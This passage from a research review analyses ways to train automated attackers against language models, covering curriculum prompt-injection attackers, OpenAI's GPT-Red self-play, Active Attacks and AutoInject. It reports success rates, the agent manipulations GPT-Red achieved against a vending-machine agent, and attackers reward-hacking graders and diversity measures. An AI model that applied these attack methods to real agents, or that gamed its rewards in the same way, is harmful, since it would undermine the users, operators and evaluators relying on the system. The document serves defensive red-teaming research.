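3. Choose the final target if any attempt against it succeeds. Otherwise choose the most robust candidate against which any attempt succeeds.
4. If the attacker beats no candidate at all, stop and report failure.
5. Train against the chosen target. If that was the final target, stop; otherwise go back to step 1.

Someone has to supply the procedure with a ranking of the candidates by robustness. The procedure also never removes a target after the attacker has trained on it, so an attacker that beats GPT-5-nano and nothing harder will return to GPT-5-nano indefinitely instead of reporting failure. A red team would have to limit the repeats.

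### What the order of targets changed

The final targets were GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, of which Terra is the more robust. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on injections from its own automated attacker, according to *GPT-Red* (2026), which may help to explain why a small untrained attacker got nowhere. These are the results on all 560 cases, where ASR@10 is the share of cases in which at least one of ten attempts succeeds:

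| Final target | Training | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Luna | RL-Hammer (Llama and Luna together) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Luna | GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Luna | GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| Terra | Terra only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Terra | RL-Hammer (Llama and Terra together) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Terra | GPT-5-nano, then Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
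| Terra | GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

Training on an easier target first is not enough by itself. The attacker learned to beat GPT-4o-mini often, but this barely helped it against Luna. Wen and colleagues saw a similar result when they warmed up on an undefended model. Starting from GPT-5-nano instead raised the success rate from 1.4% to 87.5%.

The totals include the 180 cases on which the attacker trained. On the other 380, the published percentages work out to 85% against Luna for the two-stage attacker and 39% against Terra for the three-stage one. What the attacker learned therefore carries over to new tasks, although its rate against Terra was much higher, 58%, on the training cases.

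Before the Terra stage, the attacker that had trained only on GPT-5-nano failed all 1,800 test attempts against Terra. The attacker that had also trained on Luna succeeded on 1.9% of attempts (about 34) and at least once on 6.1% of cases (about 11). That success rate was enough for the same algorithm to raise ASR@10 to 45.0% during the Terra stage.

The second percentage, 6.1%, is a better indicator of whether training can start. Unless the attacker succeeded on all ten attempts at some case, it is also the observed share of groups of ten that are informative. If successes had been spread evenly, a 1.9% success rate would have made about 17% of groups informative, so the successes were concentrated in a few cases. A test that accepts any nonzero success rate would also accept one success in 1,800 attempts, and training at that rate might take a very long time to start.

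Yin and colleagues report this test only for the Terra stage. They attribute the failure of the GPT-4o-mini sequence to Luna blocking nearly everything the attacker wrote. This explanation fits the final result, but they give no measurement from before the Luna stage for either starting target.

### Reusing a trained attacker

The three-stage attacker also broke models it had never trained against. The last of the six in this table is a Qwen model with SecOPD, a defence designed to resist attackers who adapt to it.

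| Target | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash-0731 | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% |

The untrained attacker scored 0% on five of these and had an ASR@10 of 0.2% on Muse-Spark-1.2, so nearly all of the ability came from training. Transfer depended on the kind of task as well as the target. Against GPT-6-Luna, ASR@10 was 80% on the GitHub cases, 47% on the everyday errands and 15% on shopping. The attacker had trained on the same GitHub cases against other models, so familiarity with them may explain part of the overall 47.3%.

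The attacker did less well on AgentDojo, a benchmark it had not been trained on. Across the 629 cases, it reached an ASR@10 of 29.9% against Terra. The attacker from the end of the Luna stage reached 72.5% against Luna.

A trained attacker can also serve as the starting point for training against a new target. Yin and colleagues continued training theirs against Muse-Spark-1.2, again on the GitHub cases, and its ASR@10 on the full benchmark rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. Without further training, the same attacker reached 73.9% against the newer Muse-Spark-1.3, which Meta had reported to be better at resisting prompt injection. The attacker that had skipped the Muse-Spark-1.2 stage reached 22.0%.

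The same should be possible for GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in its family. The three-stage attacker had an ASR@10 of 7.3% against it, about the same as at the start of the Terra stage. Sol costs much more to query, and Yin and colleagues could not afford to train against it.

### How far the results support the explanation

Yin and colleagues attribute their results to the choice of intermediate targets. The successful attackers may also simply have had more training, since the best sequence for Terra had three stages and the one that failed had two. *Climbing the Hill* does not give the number of training steps in each stage or compare sequences with the same total.

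More training cannot be the full explanation. The Luna sequence that began with GPT-4o-mini and the one that began with GPT-5-nano both had two stages, but one did about 60 times as well as the other. The evidence is weaker for Terra. The attacker that went straight from GPT-5-nano to Terra failed all 1,800 attempts at the GitHub cases before the Terra stage, but afterwards it succeeded on about 22 in 1,800 attempts (1.2%) at the same cases. Yin and colleagues say this stage started with no learning signal, but the attacker may have found a few successes during training and begun to learn from them. Training longer on Terra, or on GPT-5-nano before the switch, might have improved the result.

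It is also unclear whether the targets have to come one after another. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, a 2026 study of robots learning to walk over difficult terrain, separated the effect of training order from the effect of including easy cases, and found that whether order mattered depended on the robot. A curriculum that responded to the robot's progress did best overall, reaching the top group in 13 of 20 comparisons. Random sampling from all levels was never among the best methods, but a different unordered mixture was among the best in every test on one robot.

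The equivalent test for an attacker would be to train on GPT-5-nano, Luna and Terra together. Yin and colleagues' comparison with RL-Hammer is not that test, because their version paired the final target with an undefended Llama model. Training on GPT-4o-mini also prepared the attacker poorly for Luna, so RL-Hammer may have failed because the Llama model was too weak a target. Wen and colleagues got good results on GPT-5 when they included GPT-5-mini among the training targets. Joint training with a better intermediate target might work on Luna too, although it would take more queries because every injection has to run against every target.

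The gap between 1.4% and 87.5% on 560 test cases is too large for the choice of cases to explain, but it might be due to chance in training. *Climbing the Hill* gives only one set of results for each sequence and does not report how many random seeds it used. RL-Hammer attackers learned different strategies when Wen and colleagues changed the seed. If the GPT-4o-mini attacker happened to learn a strategy that fails against Luna, another run with the same targets might have gone better. Three or four repeats of each sequence would show whether GPT-5-nano is reliably the better starting target.

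### A stronger attacker

A four-billion-parameter model is a weak attacker by current standards. A larger one might occasionally beat Luna from the start of training and need no intermediate targets. In a post on defending its Atlas browser against prompt injection, OpenAI says that it trains frontier models directly as attackers and that the attacker improves as the underlying model does. The post does not compare this with starting from a small model, so it does not show how much a stronger starting model helps.

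*Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a study of agents that write weather reports, offers an indirect comparison. It trained models of two sizes, with and without a preliminary stage of simpler tasks, and measured how often their tool calls returned nothing valid. The preliminary stage reduced this failure rate from 21.5% to 2.4% for the 4-billion-parameter model, but only from 0.9% to 0.3% for the 27-billion-parameter model, which had less need of it. The agents given the preliminary stage also had more training in total, so its benefit may be smaller than it appears.

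For red teaming, this would probably postpone the problem, because developers also strengthen their targets. An attacker that succeeds easily against Luna may get no reward against the next model. Nobody has yet published the simplest test, which is to repeat Yin and colleagues' direct training with larger attackers and find the size at which they start to earn reward.

### Making an easier version of the target

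Sometimes no suitable intermediate target exists. A developer's newest model may be far more robust than any other available model, or the failure of interest may be specific to it. Lowering the target's reasoning effort is unlikely to provide one. Doing so made Terra only slightly easier to attack, with the three-stage attacker's ASR@10 at 48.4% at low effort and 43.6% at high.

Someone with access to the target's weights can make easier versions of it. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, did this for jailbreaks. They fine-tuned a copy of the target so that it rarely refused, and recorded the change in its weights as Δ*W*. Adding only part of this change to the original weights *W*₀ gives a model in between:

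*W* = *W*₀ + α Δ*W*

At α = 1 the target hardly ever refuses, and at α = 0 it is the original model. This α is unrelated to the one in RL-Hammer's reward. By default, the attacker, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained against targets with α set to 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. It moved to the next target whenever the average score of a group reached 60 out of 100.

The experimenters chose requests on which an attacker without reinforcement learning had failed in thousands of attempts against the original target. They used two open-weight models, one of them both with and without reasoning, and four requests for each, for a total of 12 settings with three seeds each. Direct training succeeded in one of the 12. The sequence did better in all 12, but its average single-attempt success rate ranged from below 1% to 61%, and some runs never succeeded. This variation between seeds is a reason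 for caution about sequences tried only once.

They also varied the number of steps in one setting, which tests the size of the jump between targets more directly than *Climbing the Hill* does. With strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0, all three runs reached the original target and then failed there. With five or ten equal steps, the scores were consistently high. More time on the original target is unlikely to explain this, because runs with fewer steps reach it sooner and spend the rest of training on it. Moving on too early also did harm, as one of the three runs with a threshold of 20 instead of 60 got stuck before it reached the original target.

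Direct training sometimes works as well as training against a sequence of targets. When Burzyński and colleagues trained a single attacker on eight requests at once, direct training against gpt-oss-120b led to success on 56.4% of attempts at unseen requests, compared with 54.3% for the sequence. The easier requests may have prepared the attacker for the harder ones. Against the other target, gemma-4-31b-it, the sequence reached 44.2% and direct training only 7.0%, with two of the three direct runs at essentially zero. A varied set of tasks can therefore replace a sequence of targets, provided that the attacker already succeeds at some of the tasks. The attacker had no such initial success on AgentDyn's GitHub cases against Luna or Terra.

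The method has two limits here. First, an outside red team cannot alter the weights of a closed model, though the model's developer can. Second, the reward in these experiments came from a judge model that scored each response from 0 to 100. Other judge models agreed with its pass-or-fail decisions on roughly 78% to 90% of a sample, while a second run of the same judge agreed on 93%. The task required a judge because no simple program can decide whether a long technical answer is correct. The same series of weakened targets could be used with a program that checks tool calls, but the fine-tuning would have to make the target more willing to follow planted instructions. Nobody seems to have tried this for prompt injection.

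### Which failures the attacker learns to find

Training against a sequence of targets does not change how failures are verified. In *Climbing the Hill*, the reward is 1 only when a target carries out the injected task, and no model scores unsuccessful attempts by how promising they look. People still choose and rank the candidate targets, but this does not affect what counts as a failure.

The choice affects which failures the attacker is likely to find. Suppose one kind of injection works on Terra but never on GPT-5-nano. During the GPT-5-nano stage it earns 0 every time, and whenever another injection in its group succeeds, training makes it less probable. By the time the attacker reaches Terra, it may have stopped writing injections of that kind. It will instead tend to exploit weaknesses that the targets share. RL-Hammer's reward is better in this respect, because an injection that works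 only on the strong target still earns α.

The transfer results are consistent with this. The attacker beat six models it never trained on, so it must have learned weaknesses they share. The Terra stage also improved its results on Luna, from 87.5% to 93.8%. Shared weaknesses are worth finding because one attack then threatens many systems, but a developer also needs to know about failures unique to its own model.

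Some direct evidence suggests that the training target shapes what an attacker learns. *Heads of Security* (2026), a paper on a defence against prompt injection, trained RL-Hammer attackers against two differently defended models and found that the attackers used different strategies on the same goals. It shows only two matched examples, too few to establish how general the difference is. A single attacker also tends to repeat itself, as *PIPETTE* points out, so a strategy learned at an early stage may persist through the last.

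Wen and colleagues tried to solve this by adding rewards for injections that differed from one another, as measured by shared wording and similarity in meaning. The measured variety went up, and the attacks still succeeded at least 97% of the time. But when the researchers read the injections, they often found the same strategy with different capitalization or irrelevant text around it. The variety measure was open to reward hacking, although the check on success was sound.

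A safer way to look for missed failures is to train several attackers against the same final target, using different sequences of earlier targets or different seeds, and compare what they find. Each run would keep the original reward, but every repeat would add compute. It would also be useful to compare these attackers with a few trained directly on the final target from a stronger starting model, because no earlier target would have trained those few away from failures that only the final target has.

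## GPT-Red: an attacker and its defenders trained together

Yin and colleagues had to find intermediate targets for their attacker and rank them by robustness. Self-play avoids this by training the target, called a *defender*, at the same time as the attacker, so that the defender becomes harder to beat as the attacker improves. *GPT-Red*, published by OpenAI in July 2026, describes an attacker trained this way, which OpenAI keeps for internal use. The training run used about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and OpenAI calls it the largest documented safety training run.

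### The training loop

Each round of training has seven steps:

1. The system draws an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one defender.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go, usually the output of a tool, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak a key.
3. The attacker drafts attacks, tries them on the defender, and submits one.
4. The system checks whether the submitted attack follows the rules of the exercise. If it does not, the reward is 0.
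5. The system inserts the attack in the chosen place, and the defender carries on with its task from there.
6. Checks written for that environment compute a reward for the attacker and one for the defender.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The rules limit the attacker to what an outsider could plausibly control. It may change one tool response or a few unprivileged files. In a web search, for example, it can replace one result but not alter the search tool. Some environments also restrict the attack's length or format. Without such rules, the attacker could earn reward by rewriting parts of the conversation that no real attacker can reach.

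Some of the rule checks are programs and others are language models, so step 4 already depends partly on a model's judgement. A wrong verdict there can deny a legitimate attack its reward or let an unrealistic one through, but it cannot make a failed attack count as successful. OpenAI describes the checks as highly effective based on a qualitative assessment, but gives no error rate.

The defender earns its reward for both resisting the attack and completing the user's original task. The second condition matters because models trained to resist conflicting instructions can learn to refuse too much (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026, *IH-Challenge*). A defender that refused everything would resist every injection, and its attacker would never earn another reward.

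### Keeping the defender beatable

Self-play does not solve a cold start, because if the attacker never succeeds, training the defender can only make success harder. OpenAI avoided this problem by starting GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. When researchers asked GPT-5.5 for a single injection per scenario, with no chance to test it first, it did about as well as human red teamers against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red was therefore likely to succeed sometimes from the start, unlike the small Qwen attacker that failed 5,600 times in a row against GPT-5.6 models.

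OpenAI studied what happens next in smaller experiments, using an attacker that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests and a small GPT-5-series defender. The tasks came from a dataset that Guo and colleagues built around the *instruction hierarchy*, the order in which a model should prioritize instructions from its system prompt, developer, user and tools. In each task, a high-priority message contains an instruction, and the attacker writes a lower-priority message to make the defender violate that instruction.

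The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy, fell when the defender learned to resist that strategy, and rose again with the next one. Simple attacks appeared early in training and more elaborate ones later. The defender thus provided a curriculum in which each version was only slightly harder to attack than the last, and nobody had to choose targets.

In this kind of competition, the attacker could also forget old strategies as it learned new ones. To check for this, OpenAI ran saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. Attackers trained against a fixed defender were good mainly at beating that defender and were more likely to settle on a single strategy.

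Attackers also settled on a narrow class of attacks when they trained with only one defender, even if that defender was learning too. OpenAI therefore used many defenders, including models robust to different kinds of attack. In one early run with nine frozen defenders, the researchers tested attacks that had worked on one defender against the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, so the attacker had learned some weaknesses specific to individual models. A fixed sequence of targets may train it to ignore such weaknesses. OpenAI gives variety as its reason for using a mixed population, but the mix probably also keeps rewards coming, because the attacker can still beat the weaker defenders while the strongest resist it.

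It is less clear how much the defenders learned during the main run. OpenAI says they trained simultaneously with GPT-Red, but also that GPT-Red trained on a suite of past models up to GPT-5.5. Those models may have been starting points for the defenders, or some of them may have stayed frozen. GPT-5.6 was not among them. According to the *GPT-Red* announcement, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on injections that GPT-Red wrote after its own training had finished.

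### Trying an attack before submitting it

GPT-Red can query the defender during an *episode*, which runs from receiving a goal to submitting an attack. It writes a draft attack to a file and calls a tool that inserts the draft in the chosen place, runs the defender and returns what the defender did. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again.

The tool can also return comments from judge models and the defender's log-likelihoods, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the defender gave to pieces of text. A log-likelihood can show that a draft made a forbidden action more likely even though the defender did not take it. Other designs reward the attacker for raising that probability.

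In GPT-Red's training, these signals inform the attacker but do not count toward its reward. The system discards the trial runs and bases the reward on a new run with the submitted attack. If a judge highly rates a draft that does not work, the attacker may waste a few queries on it, and it receives a reward of 0 if it submits the draft. If the judge's rating were the reward, training would teach the attacker to write drafts that the judge rates highly, whether or not they work. Because the reward depends on the new run instead, an attacker that has learned to ignore an unreliable judge will receive more reward than one that relies on it.

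But the feedback can't replace the reward, so the attacker still learns nothing from a group of episodes that all fail. The tool helps with sparse reward only by making episodes more likely to succeed.

In one published episode, the defender had to follow a sorting rule, and the attacker wrote a script that tried five versions of an attack five times each. Four versions made the defender break the rule every time, and the fifth did so once. The attacker then submitted one of the four reliable versions. Repeating each attack turned a yes-or-no outcome into a success rate the attacker could use to compare versions, without a judge to estimate how promising each one was. This only works once some attempts succeed, because versions that all fail five times out of five can't be ranked.

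To measure the tool's value, OpenAI compared two ways of attacking the instruction-hierarchy tasks. In one, an attacker made *N* independent attempts. In the other, it made *N* attempts in sequence and saw the result of each before writing the next. Sequential attempts succeeded at least once on a larger share of tasks, and their advantage was greatest when *N* was large.

The attacker in this comparison was a prompted model that did not learn from reward, so the experiment shows that feedback improves a search but not whether it improves training. In a separate test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of tool calls, and it tended to make more calls. Training may have taught GPT-Red to use the tool well, but it may also just write better first drafts.

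### Programs as graders

Programs compute the rewards for *direct* injections, in which the attacker writes a message that conflicts with higher-priority instructions. Those instructions are typically never to reveal a PIN, to make certain text replacements, or to answer in a fixed format, all of which a program can check. The rewards are often zero-sum between attacker and defender. In at least some environments, a language model also has to grade whether other instructions were followed.

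The email example is an *indirect* injection. The attacker's reward depends on whether the attack followed the rules and achieved its goal. OpenAI does not say how often a program judges this rather than a model. Goals such as running a command or posting a key to an outside address leave a record that a program can read.

Attackers can exploit even a check done by code. In one environment, the system prompt banned emojis and symbols, and code checked the answer for them. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the code counted the Chinese characters as a violation. OpenAI says its attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this. One training run produced an attacker that specialized in them, and OpenAI turned its attacks into a robustness benchmark, which a defender may fail without doing anything a person would object to.

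This is reward hacking, and it happened even though the verifier was a program, which is supposed to be the hardest kind to exploit. But a program makes the same error every time, so a researcher who notices it can reproduce it, correct the code and rerun the old attacks. An error in a model's judgement is harder to isolate, because the model may accept one wording and reject another for reasons nobody can inspect.

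### A rubric for harmful requests

GPT-Red also trained on jailbreaks. A simple program cannot grade these, so OpenAI used rubrics that measure how close the defender's answer comes to a maximally harmful answer to the request. The attacker is trained to raise this score and the defender to lower it.

A closeness score makes the reward less sparse. Suppose eight attempts produce no fully harmful answer, but two draw out some relevant detail. A yes-or-no check would give all eight a 0, while the rubric scores those two higher, and the attacker can learn from the difference.

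The score measures resemblance to a harmful answer, which is not the same as harm. OpenAI added two filters to stop the attacker from exploiting the gap:

- The first rejects attacks that already contain the disallowed content and only ask for a superficial change, such as a translation. The answer could match the maximally harmful one closely, but the user would learn nothing new.
- The second rejects attacks that do not look like a plausible conversation with a user.

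OpenAI does not say whether it had seen these tricks in training or only expected them. Either way, the designers did not trust the rubric to work alone. Comparing an answer with an ideal doesn't show where the answer's content came from, so someone had to think of the translation trick and write a rule against it, and that rule doesn't cover tricks nobody has thought of. The second filter also requires someone or something to judge what a plausible conversation looks like.

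OpenAI had a related difficulty when testing jailbreaks on an August version of its chat model. The model passes the test only if it avoids harmful assistance on every attempt. OpenAI warns in *GPT-5.6* (2026) that with many attempts, both the model and the grader have to withstand every jailbreak, so the results become more variable. If a grader wrongly marked 1% of safe answers as harmful, and its errors were independent, a perfectly safe model would fail a test of 50 attempts about 39% of the time. The effect could be worse in training, because an attacker that is rewarded for a grader's error will repeat it.

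GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injections. The published results are also mostly about injections, so they are little evidence of how well an attacker learns from the rubric.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of a 2025 red-teaming challenge with scenarios and goals that differed from those in training. Against GPT-5.1, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, while human red teamers succeeded in 13%, according to the announcement of *GPT-Red*. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the real agent to do three things that can be confirmed without a judge: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

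GPT-5.6 resisted GPT-Red much better than its predecessors did, and GPT-Red's success rate in the same challenge fell below 4%. When OpenAI replayed the attacks that humans had written for the challenge, its grader recorded one success, which a human reviewer found to be a grading error. This is only one case, but it illustrates the risk that grader errors outnumber real successes when successes are rare.

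Other tests were harder for GPT-5.6. OpenAI ranked some of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also kept several datasets and all agentic coding tasks out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on these tests, so many of the attacks GPT-Red had already found still worked.

The published experiments do not show which parts of the method matter most. One of the small experiments compared defenders trained against a prompted attacker, a prompted attacker with the query tool, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker became robust fastest and ended up the most robust. This supports training the attacker, but OpenAI has not published a version of the main run without the query tool, the population of defenders or the rule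 checks. It also has not reported how much of GPT-Red's advantage comes from the scale of its training.

All of these figures come from the developer, and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the tests with GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) makes the point that independent testing is still needed to show whether the results transfer to other settings. The same article reports GPT-Red's average success rates with indirect injections against the three GPT-5.6 models:

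| Model | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 2.94% |

Yin and colleagues found the opposite order, with Luna the easiest of the three to beat and Sol the hardest. The two sets of tests used different tasks, and the differences in OpenAI's figures are small. But all three models had trained on GPT-Red's injections, and Luna's resistance to GPT-Red evidently did not protect it from an attacker that trained directly against it.

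### Whether the next attacker will run short of reward

OpenAI expects each more robust model to give the next attacker a better learning signal, and that attacker would help make the next model more robust. It calls this a flywheel. The argument holds while the defender is weak, because an attacker that always succeeds learns as little as one that always fails. Once the attacker fails most of the time, further robustness reduces the signal.

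OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how far this has gone. Astra, the company's current flagship, continued the GPT-Red approach, and its resistance to indirect injections rose to 99.79% per query from 96.23% for its predecessor. On the instruction-hierarchy tests, which use direct injections, it resisted 99.99%. The formula for informative groups turns these rates into the number of attempts that an attacker would need, using groups of eight:

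| Defender and kind of injection | Success per attempt | Informative groups | Attempts per informative group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, indirect | 3.77% | 26% | 30 |
| Astra, indirect | 0.21% | 1.7% | 480 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, direct | 0.05% | 0.4% | 2,000 |
| Astra, direct | 0.01% | 0.08% | 10,000 |

These numbers are rough. They are calculated as if successes were spread evenly over the cases, but a few easy cases probably account for most successes. A newly trained attacker might also succeed more often. But if an attacker began at these rates, it would need about 16 times as many attempts to learn from indirect injections against Astra as against Sol.

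The query tool could raise the success rate of each episode. Suppose each query has an independent 0.21% chance of success, and an attack that works once will work again when the attacker submits it. With 100 queries per episode, 19% of episodes would succeed, and 81% of groups of eight episodes would be informative. But each group would take 800 queries, or about 980 for every informative group, twice as many as without the tool. Independent queries therefore save nothing, so any savings have to come from using each failure to write a better next attempt. This is why the comparison of sequential and independent queries matters.

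Keeping older models among the defenders would give the attacker easier successes, though it would still have to find attacks that carry over to Astra. Starting the attacker from a stronger model should also help. OpenAI could start the next one from Astra, as it started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5.

Astra still has failures to find. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, ran 1,810 attacks from its prompt-injection arena against it. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6-Sol. An attacker that could already write injections like these would not face a cold start, and the successful injections could serve as demonstrations for an attacker that had not yet learned to write them.

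OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company tested Astra with its latest internal attackers. OpenAI has not published how often those attackers succeeded or whether they trained against Astra. The success rate of a new attacker in its first few hundred steps of training against Astra would show whether attackers and defenders are still making each other stronger.

### Retraining the target after each round

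*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler, alternating method: train an attacker for a while, teach the target to refuse everything that worked, and then start again with a fresh attacker. The main aim is to find varied attacks. Once the target refuses the kind of prompt that the attacker has settled on, those prompts earn less reward and the attacker has to try other kinds.

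Their attacker is a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the targets are four small open-weight models. A classifier, Llama Guard 2, reads each prompt and response and estimates the probability that the response is harmful. That probability is the reward. At regular intervals, the procedure does the following:

1. It collects the prompts whose reward reached a set threshold.
2. It tells the target to refuse each of these prompts, and records the refusals.
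3. It fine-tunes the target to give those refusals without being told.
4. It resets the attacker to its original weights and clears its stored attempts.

At the end, Yun and colleagues train a final attacker to imitate the successful prompts from every round. The target's easiest weaknesses disappear first, so later attackers have to find harder ones. Variety increased for about five rounds and then levelled off. Retraining the target added 1 hour and 18 minutes to a run of about 22.5 hours, or roughly 6%.

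The main comparison is with the same learning algorithm, GFlowNet, used against a target that does not change. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the target on prompts from each method and then attacked it with the other. Active Attacks succeeded on 31.28% of attempts against the copy trained on GFlowNet's prompts, while GFlowNet succeeded on 0.07% against the copy trained on Active Attacks' prompts. These results show that Active Attacks' prompts cover most of the range of GFlowNet's. The abstract of *Active Attacks*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, presents the numbers as an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%, but they are success rates against two differently trained targets, so they do not show that an attacker became 400 times better at beating the same model.

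Resetting the attacker would be risky against a target as strong as GPT-5.6-Terra, because Yin and colleagues' attacker needed what it had learned from weaker models to attack it. Yun and colleagues could reset their attacker because their targets were much weaker and because their reward is a probability, so even failed prompts can provide a signal.

The tradeoff is that no program confirms any of the failures. Llama Guard supplies the reward, decides which prompts count as successful, and provides the categories that Yun and colleagues use to measure variety. Some of the successes look doubtful. For example, one prompt asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether it is wrong to want to hurt people. Llama Guard files it under violent crimes, though a one-word reply seems unlikely to do much harm. The researchers also tried a second classifier and report that the method still worked, but they print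 the same success rate and margin of error as for a run with Llama Guard, so one of the entries may be a copying mistake.

Retraining the target keeps the attacker from exploiting any single classifier error for long. Once the target refuses the prompt, the classifier no longer flags the response as harmful, and the attacker gets no reward. But the target has then learned to refuse a harmless question, and the attacker moves on to the next prompt that scores well, which may also be due to a classifier error.

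## AutoInject: scoring each failed attempt against the best one so far

In Active Attacks, a classifier decides whether an attack worked. AutoInject, which Chen and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Inject*, uses a program for that decision and a language model only to judge which of two attempts looks more promising. The reward can then vary even when every attempt fails. Removing the language model's score lowered the attacker's success rate against a hard target, so the score probably helps. But GRPO's reward normalization gives the score more influence than its weight in the reward suggests.

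### One comparison for each attempt

The attacker is a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. It writes a suffix of at most 30 tokens, which AutoInject appends to one of AgentDojo's ready-made injection templates. Each training run starts from the untrained model and covers one pair of a user task and an injected task. The attacker writes suffixes in groups of eight. The run ends after 260 queries to the target (about 32 groups), or earlier if a suffix makes the target complete both tasks. AgentDojo has 949 pairs, so attacking all of them can take up to about 247,000 queries.

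After each attempt, AgentDojo's programs return a security score, which is 1 if the target carried out the injected task, and a utility score, which is 1 if it completed the user's task. Then the judge, GPT-4o-mini, reads a description of both tasks, the new suffix and a *reference* suffix, which is the highest-scoring one so far. It writes out its reasoning and ends with a 1 if it considers the new suffix more effective and a 0 otherwise. AutoInject looks up the probabilities that the judge gave to these two labels and rescales them to add up to one. The share that goes to "1" is the preference score. The full reward is

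R = α × security + β × utility + γ × preference

with α at 0.7 and β at 0.3. The third weight falls as the run uses up its queries:

| Queries used so far | γ |
|---|---|
| 0 to 25 | 0.8 |
| 26 to 77 | 0.5 |
| 78 to 129 | 0.3 |
| 130 or more | 0.1 |

Chen and colleagues chose this schedule so that the judge's preferences would guide the attacker early on, when successes are rare, and the programs' results would dominate later. At the start, a failed suffix can score higher than a successful one. A failed suffix that leaves the user's task intact and gets a preference of 0.9 scores 0.3 + 0.72 = 1.02, while a successful one that disrupts the task and gets a preference of 0.3 scores 0.7 + 0.24 = 0.94. Once γ falls to 0.3, this can no longer happen, because a failure scores at most 0.6 and a success at least 0.7.

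### Results on AgentDojo

Chen and colleagues compared AutoInject with six fixed templates and a random search. The random search uses the same reward and number of queries as AutoInject but doesn't train a model. It changes 30% of the best suffix at random and keeps the result if it scores higher. The table gives the share of pairs on which the attack succeeded.

| Target | Best template | Random search | AutoInject |
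|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 23.60% | 34.04% | 58.00% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.87% | 45.84% | 50.37% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.48% | 45.03% | 47.97% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 8.01% | 34.04% | 39.62% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 5.69% | 7.64% | 12.59% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.60% | 4.84% | 11.49% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.12% | not run | 21.88% |

The comparison with templates favors AutoInject, because it gets up to 260 tries at each pair and its rates appear to count a pair if any try worked, while a template seems to get a single try. The random search is a fairer baseline, and AutoInject's lead over it is small except on Gemini-2.5-flash and, in relative terms, on Claude-3.5-Sonnet and GPT-5-nano. The random search also has exactly the same score on both Gemini models, which could be a coincidence or a copying mistake. If it is a mistake, the largest gap in the table may be wrong.

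The result on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger version of the model that PISmith attacked, comes from only 32 pairs, chosen as the hardest in the benchmark. AutoInject succeeded on seven of them and the best template succeeded on one. The 95% confidence interval for AutoInject's success rate runs from 11% to 39%.

AutoInject did about as well as an evolutionary search against two small open-weight models. The search keeps a population of suffixes and asks a language model to vary the better ones. On one model, AutoInject succeeded 42.5% of the time and the search 40%; on the other, both succeeded 35% of the time. Against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo's 144 banking pairs, AutoInject reached 36.57% and the search 13.9%. Both methods had a judge and the same number of queries, so having a judge can't explain this gap. The search was Chen and colleagues' reimplementation, which used a much weaker model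 to write the variations than the original did.

Chen and colleagues presented AutoInject at ICML in 2026 and released their code, but independent results are hard to find. *AutoPI* (2026), a later comparison of automated attackers, left AutoInject out for reasons of fit and time.

### Removing the judge

To test the preference score directly, Chen and colleagues switched off the judge, the training, or both on the banking pairs. Without training, the model keeps writing suffixes until it runs out of queries.

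| Version | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoInject | 97.69% | 36.57% |
| Training without the judge | 95.14% | 25.00% |
| Judge without training | 88.32% | 19.44% |
| Neither | 90.51% | 17.36% |

On GPT-4.1-nano, where the attacker usually succeeds anyway, the judge makes little difference. On GPT-5-nano it adds about 12 points, which fits the idea that partial credit matters most when successes are rare. The two confidence intervals overlap, but treating the two sets of results as independent samples gives a 95% interval for the gap of roughly 1 to 22 points, which excludes zero. That interval doesn't account for random variation between training runs, and the paper lists only one random seed.

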